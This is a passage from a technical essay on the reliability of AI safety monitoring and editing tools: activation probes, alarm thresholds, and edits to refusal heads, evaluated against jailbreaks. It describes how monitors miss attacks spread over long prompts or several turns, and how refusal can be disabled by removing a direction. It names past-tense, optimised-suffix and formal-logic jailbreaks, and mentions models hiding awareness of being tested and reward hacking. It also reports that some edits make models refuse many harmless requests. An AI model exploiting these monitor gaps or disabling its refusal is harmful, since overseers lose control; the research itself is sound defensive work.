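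### Probes that work in million-token prompts

The strongest case that fixed probes can be made to work comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For most of the probes, the training texts were all short. They tested the probes on very long prompts, which they made by placing a short request before, after or among large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

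A probe of this kind scores every token, and the simplest way to combine the scores into one verdict is to take their mean. Suppose a request has 20 harmful tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is (200 − 80)/100 = 1.2, which is above zero, so the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of a million tokens, the mean is almost exactly −1, even though the harmful tokens still score 10 each.

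An attention probe takes a weighted mean and learns which tokens deserve more weight. This helps, but not enough. If each harmful token counts 150 times as much as a harmless one, the 20 harmful tokens have 97% of the weight in the short prompt and 0.3% in the long one. (Kramár and colleagues describe the attention probe's problem as too many alarms on long prompts, but in their results it raised none on the harmless ones and missed most of the attacks.)

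The MultiMax probe has several heads that each score tokens differently, and it adds up the highest score from each head instead of averaging over tokens. Harmless tokens can't dilute a maximum, but a very long prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token that scores high by accident. If that happens to one token in a million, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one.

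The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes an attention-weighted mean over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these means. The averaging usually dilutes the effect of a single stray token, but a request several words long still produces a high score.

| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long prompts | Attacks missed in multi-turn conversations |
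|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Attention over ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

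The scores of individual tokens evidently kept their meaning in long prompts, since the MultiMax probe missed almost no attacks in them despite being trained without any long prompts. The simpler probes failed because of how they combined the scores. Similarly, the guard-model heads described earlier still attended to a harmful passage at 32,000 words but lost influence over the verdict.

An automated search supports this diagnosis. Kramár and colleagues had a language model write and refine about 2,500 probe designs, starting from the attention probe. Two of the best designs they examined used maxima much as MultiMax does.

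Training data also matters. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training of the ordinary attention probe, the share of attacks it missed in long prompts fell from 88% to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. All the probes also trained on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and on conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. The selected probe still missed 26% of the attacks in new conversations that became malicious in this way. The intent in such a conversation may be spread over several messages, so that no ten-token window would contain it. The moving-average probe missed far fewer of these attacks but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues conclude that reliable detection needs both a suitable design and varied training data.

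The miss rates partly reflect how Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold. Because attacks are rare, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the 8% of prompts where the probe's scores were least certain produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the error bars are wide. Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check every prompt.

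Google now uses misuse probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini. This is good evidence that a fixed probe can be useful despite large changes in context. But the published tests cover only the user's input and one kind of harm, and none checks for the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found. A probe for malware requests may be less exposed to reversals than a probe for factuality, because a request for working malware is harmful whatever character the model is playing.

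### From a score to an alarm

Even a probe whose scores mean the same thing across contexts needs a threshold to work as an alarm. Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm.

Suppose a probe scores all ten harmful cases above 92 of 100 harmless cases and below the other eight. Its AUROC is 0.92. But if the developer can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of harmless cases, the threshold has to be higher than all ten harmful scores, so the probe catches none of the harmful cases.

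Something close to this happened in an audit published in October 2026. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, fixed each monitor's threshold in advance on separate data, aiming for false alarms on no more than 5% or 10% of harmless cases. This table gives the results for one monitor in each of four settings:

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at the 5% limit | Caught at the 10% limit |
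|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in a tool's output | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Whether a web-browsing agent's task will fail | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The monitors in the first two rows combine activations with the visible text. In those settings, adding activations to a text-only monitor raised detection at the 5% limit by 26 and 11 percentage points, so the probes were useful. Detection still fell short of Gao's 80% target.

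In the third setting, another monitor read the activation at the last token of each request. Its threshold was meant to keep the false alarm rate to at most 10%, but on the test tasks it flagged 18.7% of harmless cases. Gao calculates that a rate this high would have had a less than 0.2% chance of occurring if the test tasks had come from the same distribution as the tasks used to set the threshold. Only the tasks differed between the two sets, since the model and the probe were the same.

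The fourth setting has no threshold because Gao had only 23 independent harmless tasks, too few to set one. If a threshold would raise false alarms on 5% of harmless tasks, the chance that 59 independent harmless tasks all stay below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or slightly under 5%. A developer therefore needs at least 59 such tasks to be 95% confident of keeping false alarms below 5%, and at least 29 for a limit of 10%. The web agent produced thousands of activations, but many came from the same task, so they weren't independent.

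Repeated checks within one task cause a further problem. If a monitor checks a harmless task *n* times, and each check has an independent probability *p* of a false alarm, then

probability of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 5%, this is 40% after 10 checks and 64% after 20. Real checks within a task are rarely independent, so the true figure is usually lower. Still, a rate that seems tolerable for one token or one action can be far too high for an agent that takes dozens of steps.

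The two agent experiments were small, used a single layer of one seven-billion-parameter model, and fell slightly short of the number of test cases Gao had planned. In the third setting, Gao counted ten attempts at a task as one case, so the results don't describe an agent that tries each task once. Gao doesn't argue that activation monitors fail in general, but the audit shows that a probe is usable as an alarm only if its false-alarm rate per whole task is tolerable on tasks unlike those used to set its threshold. Developers should ask whether this is true of the probes in Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which reports that probes can detect in real time when a model is cheating to get a high score.

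### Anthropic's view of its own monitors

Some developers now want to rely more on activations because they expect other evidence about models to become less informative. Anthropic's interpretability team gives this as one reason for its turn towards near-term safety work (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

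Anthropic already runs monitors of this kind on models in use. Lindsey says tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of these monitors, but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes many monitoring techniques across the field as new, with poorly understood limits.

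*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model thought it was being tested but didn't say so.

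Unlike a single score, a written description could in principle show both that the model is treating a claim as true and that it is playing a spiritual teacher. But the translator also has fixed weights, and its training rewards descriptions for how well the other copy can rebuild the activation from them, not directly for their accuracy. A good test would be to translate the activations at each of Gemma's answers in the chakras conversation and check whether the descriptions begin to mention a role when the factuality scores reverse.

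## When a safety edit to chosen components can be relied on

A safety edit changes selected parts of a model to make its behaviour safer. It may alter the weights, or alter the activations while the model runs. The developer of the invented model, for example, might double the output of head 14.3 to make refusals harder to get round. The case for expecting such an edit to work in use has four premises:

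1. Attribution found the components that matter for the behaviour.
2. Those components also matter on the inputs, and at the tokens, that the model will meet in use.
3. Nothing else in the model restores or bypasses the function after the edit.
4. The edit leaves the model's other functions alone.

The argument works only if all four premises hold. If a developer gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41%.

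### Did attribution find the right components?

Developers often check a list of components by repeating the search on new data, or with another method, to see whether the same components rank highest. *LACUNA* (2026), which tests methods for removing knowledge from models, explains that agreement between methods isn't enough because both could be wrong. It therefore chooses where a model will store a piece of knowledge before training the model on it, so that results can be compared with a known correct location.

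In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested methods of ranking the rows of weight matrices by importance. Each row computes one output of its matrix. In five models with one to 12 billion parameters, they zeroed the rows that each method ranked as least important, which should do little harm if the ranking is right. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of its rows zeroed. The middle column gives the rank correlation between rankings made from 8 and from 128 samples of text.

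| Ranking method | Repeatability | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Weight size times input size | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| Last two methods combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The two most repeatable rankings were by far the worst, so a method can return the same list every time and still be wrong about which components matter. Even a score of 66 is poor, since an intact one-billion-parameter model from the same family scores 16.5.

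Eswar and colleagues then adapted the test to refusal in four chat models. At the last prompt token, they calculated

margin = average score of words that open a refusal − average score of words that open a compliant reply

They looked for rows that lower this margin more on harmful requests than on matched harmless ones, and gave lower scores to rows that the model needs for ordinary text. Zeroing the top-scoring rows should make the model refuse more. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows chosen by the three attribution methods raised refusal of hate-related requests from 49% to 82–85%, and refusal of crime-related requests to 84–95%. As a control, they zeroed random rows, matching the number that one of the methods had chosen in each layer. The model then refused only 27% of hate-related requests and 26% of crime-related ones, so the effect depends on which rows are zeroed, not just on how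 many are in each layer.

The refusal rates are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of 36 settings. The evidence that the edit generalises is also weaker than it looks. On SorryBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, the edited models refused 76% to 98% of the requests about hate and crime. But zeroing randomly selected rows gave 78% and 84%, so this benchmark hardly distinguishes chosen rows from random ones.

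Integrated gradients and relevance propagation both worked, although the top 1% of rows they chose barely overlapped (Jaccard index 0.03 to 0.06). Because Eswar and colleagues' edit removes rows that support compliance, this shows that compliance is easy to disrupt, as do the answers that Yavuz changed. It does not show that the model has spare ways to refuse, so it does not support their conclusion that refusal is redundant.

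Locating a function doesn't settle where to edit it either. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), three ways of locating factual recall agreed closely in each of two models. But the correlation between the location scores and the success of edits at each layer was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other, where edits worked across a much wider range of layers.

### Heads behind one particular failure

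Even an accurate list of components may cover the wrong inputs. Chat models that refuse a harmful request often answer when the user asks how people did the same thing in the past. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) developed a defence against this failure. They collected requests that a model refuses in the present tense but answers in the past tense, and others that it refuses in both. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for each group and kept the heads that appeared only in the first group's circuits. This left 11 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and seven to ten in each of three other models.

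Zeroing these heads helped a little. Park and colleagues then tried scaling, which multiplies each number in a head's output by a factor trained to make the model refuse. In the full method, ASGuard, they fine-tuned the model's weights on refusals with the scaling switched on, then removed the scaling. This is meant to force the model to learn a way to refuse that doesn't depend on the heads behind the failure.

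These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, ordered by how often the model refused harmless requests that look harmful:

| Edit | Past-tense attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 29% | 68% |
| Zeroing the 11 heads | 29% | 35% | 65% |
| Scaling ten random heads | 25% | 43% | 67% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 21% | 51% | 68% |
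| Scaling the 11 heads | 13% | 66% | 64% |
| ASGuard | 8% | 67% | 68% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 3% | 80% | 68% |
| ASGuard on ten random heads | 5% | 89% | 68% |

ASGuard describes its method as surgical, and the method stopped most of the attacks while preserving general knowledge. But it was less precise than that suggests, because the model also refused more than twice as many harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share refused rose from 13% to 71%.

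The table also suggests that much of the protection doesn't depend much on which heads are chosen. Almost regardless of the edit, attacks succeed less often as the model refuses more harmless requests. A straight line between the two ordinary fine-tuning runs gives an attack success rate of about 11% at the rate where ASGuard refuses harmless requests, compared with ASGuard's 8%. The choice of heads may explain this three-point difference, but it is small for a benchmark of 100 requests.

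The row edits also had side effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attribution methods' edits for hate and crime raised refusal of harmless but alarming-looking requests from 30% to between 66% and 88%, and lowered the model's school mathematics score, originally 51%, by 22 to 34 points. For medical and legal requests, some of the edits zeroed 10% of all rows and left the model unable to do the mathematics at all.

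Park and colleagues also searched the same Llama model for heads behind two other attacks. They found four heads for GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a request, and two for LogiBreak, which restates the request in formal logic. The only head on more than one list was head 0.3, which was on the past-tense and GCG lists.

Park and colleagues then ran Sahara, the search by Zhou and colleagues that scores heads over a whole dataset. The heads it found were often ones that appeared in the circuits for both successful and failed attacks, and less often ones specific to the past-tense failure. They give no figure for the overlap, but the result is what one would expect if averaging over a dataset finds the heads that support refusal in general and misses those involved when refusal fails in one particular way.

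### Removing a behaviour and strengthening one

Another component is most likely to take over when a developer wants to remove a behavior. Suppose a model can give dangerous advice by any of three independent routes, each of which works on half of all prompts. It gives the advice on 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of prompts. Blocking one route lowers this only to 75%, so the developer has to find all three. Strengthening a behavior is easier in this respect. If the developer adds one route to refusal that works on 90% of harmful requests, the model refuses at least 90% of them, whatever its other routes do.

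*FIT to Forget* (2026) similarly argues that knowledge may lie in several layers of a model, and that deletion has to cover all of them. The paper's method therefore re-estimates at each step which layers matter. Self-repair also makes deletion harder.

Removal mostly worked in a small experiment from 2026. The researcher ran a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice alongside the original model, and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at 17 attention heads with the original's. On 36 new medical questions, the number of safe answers rose from 3 to 27, compared with 30 for the original. Removing a single direction instead produced only 10 safe answers.

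The experiment covered one training run per model, and a language model judged the answers. The repair also raised the score on unrelated science questions by much more than replacing random components did, so its effect wasn't confined to medical advice. It worked by restoring the original activations, which requires having the original model. The repair's success doesn't show that the 17 heads caused the bad advice, since the fine-tuning had changed MLP weights, yet all the components that repaired the model were attention heads.

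An edit that strengthens a behaviour may also make the model refuse harmless requests, as ASGuard did, or have the opposite effect later in a conversation, as steering did in Gemma.

### Training refusal to use more heads

Huang and colleagues spread refusal over more heads with a method they call attention-head dropout. They train a model further on 256 harmful instructions paired with its own responses. At each step they switch off every head with probability 0.5, and double the output of the remaining heads to keep the average the same. Because the heads that are off keep changing, the model can't rely on any small group of them. They also train on ordinary instructions with all the heads on, and minimise

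0.2 × error on harmful instructions (about half the heads off) + 0.8 × error on ordinary instructions (all heads on)

After this training, removing each prompt's top heads increased harmful replies much more slowly. Under four jailbreak attacks, the original models gave harmful replies to between 38% and 100% of requests. Training reduced this to 2% or less in three models, though in Qwen-2 it was still 21% under one attack. Refusal of harmless requests changed by less than three percentage points in every model, a far better result than ASGuard's.

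Huang and colleagues don't report what the same training would achieve without dropout, so some of the improvement may come from more safety training. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare their method with ordinary safety training in *No Single Neuron of Failure*. The method switches off the 8,000 neurons that contribute most to refusal, and a random 15% of the others at each token, while training the model to refuse anyway. In their hardest test, which removes safety neurons from the finished model, Qwen2.5-7B answered 279 of 313 harmful requests before either kind of training, 245 after ordinary safety training and nine after their method. For Llama-3.2-3B the figures were 176, 22 and seven, so ordinary safety training accounted for most of the gain in that model.

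Having several refusal directions doesn't by itself protect a model. Earlier studies had found more than one, but in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) disabled refusal in the four models they tested by removing a single direction. Their training method finds a refusal direction, removes it at every layer and token, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then looks for a new direction and repeats the process, keeping the earlier ones removed. After this training, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models still answered 88.5% of harmless test prompts.

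*Mask2Shield* (2026) explains why spreading refusal across more of the network should make it harder to disable. Someone who wants to disable it has to remove more of the network and loses more of the model's abilities. But spreading could also make the developer's work harder. Editing five heads would have less effect, a monitor on five heads would pick up less of the signal, and an auditor who ablated heads one at a time might find none that mattered.

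The training also makes old lists of safety components unreliable. *NeuronGuard* (2026), another method for spreading refusal, periodically re-identifies the safety neurons because a list made at the start "quickly becomes stale" as the weights change. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns more generally about relying on fixed locations during later training.

None of these studies measured whether spreading refusal across more heads makes a model harder to monitor or to edit safely. Huang and colleagues' ablations come closest, since they show that a short list of heads accounts for less of the model's refusal after dropout training. Monitoring may not become much harder, because a probe on the residual stream receives the sum of the heads' outputs, and many small contributions can add up to as clear a signal as a few large ones. A researcher could test this by training one probe on the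 residual stream and another on the ten highest-scoring heads, before and after dropout training, and comparing how many harmful requests each catches at the same false alarm rate. To test editing, the researcher could count how many heads must be edited to produce a given change in refusal.

### A test protocol

Eswar and colleagues recommend reporting four things about an edit: whether it has the intended effect, whether random components would have the same effect, what it costs in other abilities, and whether the result holds in other model families. That is a good start, but it leaves out later tokens and the possibility that other components restore the function. The four premises suggest a longer list:

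| Test | What the developer does | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token scoring | Scores components at every step of the reply and in later turns | The edited components are inactive when the model needs them |
| Held-out prompt types | Tries kinds of harm, languages and attacks that played no part in the search | The components matter only on prompts like those in the search |
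| Substituted values | Replaces outputs with those from a matched request, as well as with zeros | Zeroing did damage by giving later layers an abnormal input |
| Joint ablation | Searches again after the edit, then ablates the new top components together with the old ones | Something else restores or bypasses the function |
| Matched controls | Makes the same edit to several random sets with the same number of components in each layer | Any edit of this size would have a similar effect |
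| Double dissociation | Edits two sets of components and measures two behaviours after each edit | The edit changes something more general than its target |

Every test should include both harmless and harmful requests. If the edit involves further training, the developer also needs a control that uses the same training data but no chosen components.

### The protocol applied to ASGuard

Park and colleagues published enough detail to check ASGuard against this list. They ran attribution on each question together with a complete answer, which gave one score per connection. ASGuard also applies the same scaling factors at every token. Their results therefore can't show when in a reply the 11 heads matter.

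The training and test prompts behind the headline figure of 8% were past-tense versions of requests from the same collection of 100, so the figure doesn't measure how well the edit works on new requests. The other two attacks are a fairer test. In a model that Park and colleagues had edited only for the past-tense failure, GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 1% and LogiBreak's from 30% to 15%, so the protection extends beyond the past tense.

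The experiments zeroed and scaled the heads but did not substitute values from another request. One test would be to copy the heads' outputs from the present-tense version of a request into the past-tense run. If these heads cause the model to treat the past-tense request as a question about history, the model should then refuse.

When Park and colleagues searched again after the edit, ten of the 11 original heads no longer appeared in the circuits for successful attacks. Head 0.3 remained, and heads 14.24 and 18.0 were newly linked to the failure. These three heads are good candidates for what lets the remaining attacks through, but Park and colleagues did not ablate them together, which would be needed to find out. Probes could still read the tense of a request from some of the original heads. For head 10.19, probe accuracy rose from 71.88% to 73.44%, and Park and colleagues suggest that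 the training had sharpened its role. The reported accuracies are multiples of 1/64, so in a test of 64 prompts the increase would be one prompt.

The controls are only partly matched. Zeroing random heads reduced successful attacks by one or two points, compared with 13 for the chosen heads. This is good evidence that the chosen heads contribute to the failure. For the full method, however, there was only one random set. Its ten heads had an average layer of 19, compared with 12 for the chosen heads, so some of the difference in results could be due to depth.

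ASGuard does worst on double dissociation. Park and colleagues made separate edits based on the heads they found for GCG and for LogiBreak. If each list of heads were specific to its attack, an edit based on another attack's list should work much worse. But LogiBreak succeeded 13% of the time after the edit based on its own two heads, and 15% after the edit based on the past-tense heads. GCG succeeded 1% of the time after either its own edit or the past-tense edit. All three edited models refused between 60% and 67% of the harmless requests, up from 29%. The simplest explanation is that each edit made the model more likely to refuse in general.

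Fine-tuning on refusals could have this effect whichever heads the developer chooses, so a fairer test would leave it out. Park and colleagues could make one version of the model by scaling the past-tense heads and another by scaling the LogiBreak heads. They could adjust the scaling until both versions refuse the same share of harmless requests, then measure both attacks on each. If each version resisted the attack its heads were chosen for much better than the other attack, the heads would be specific to those failures after all.
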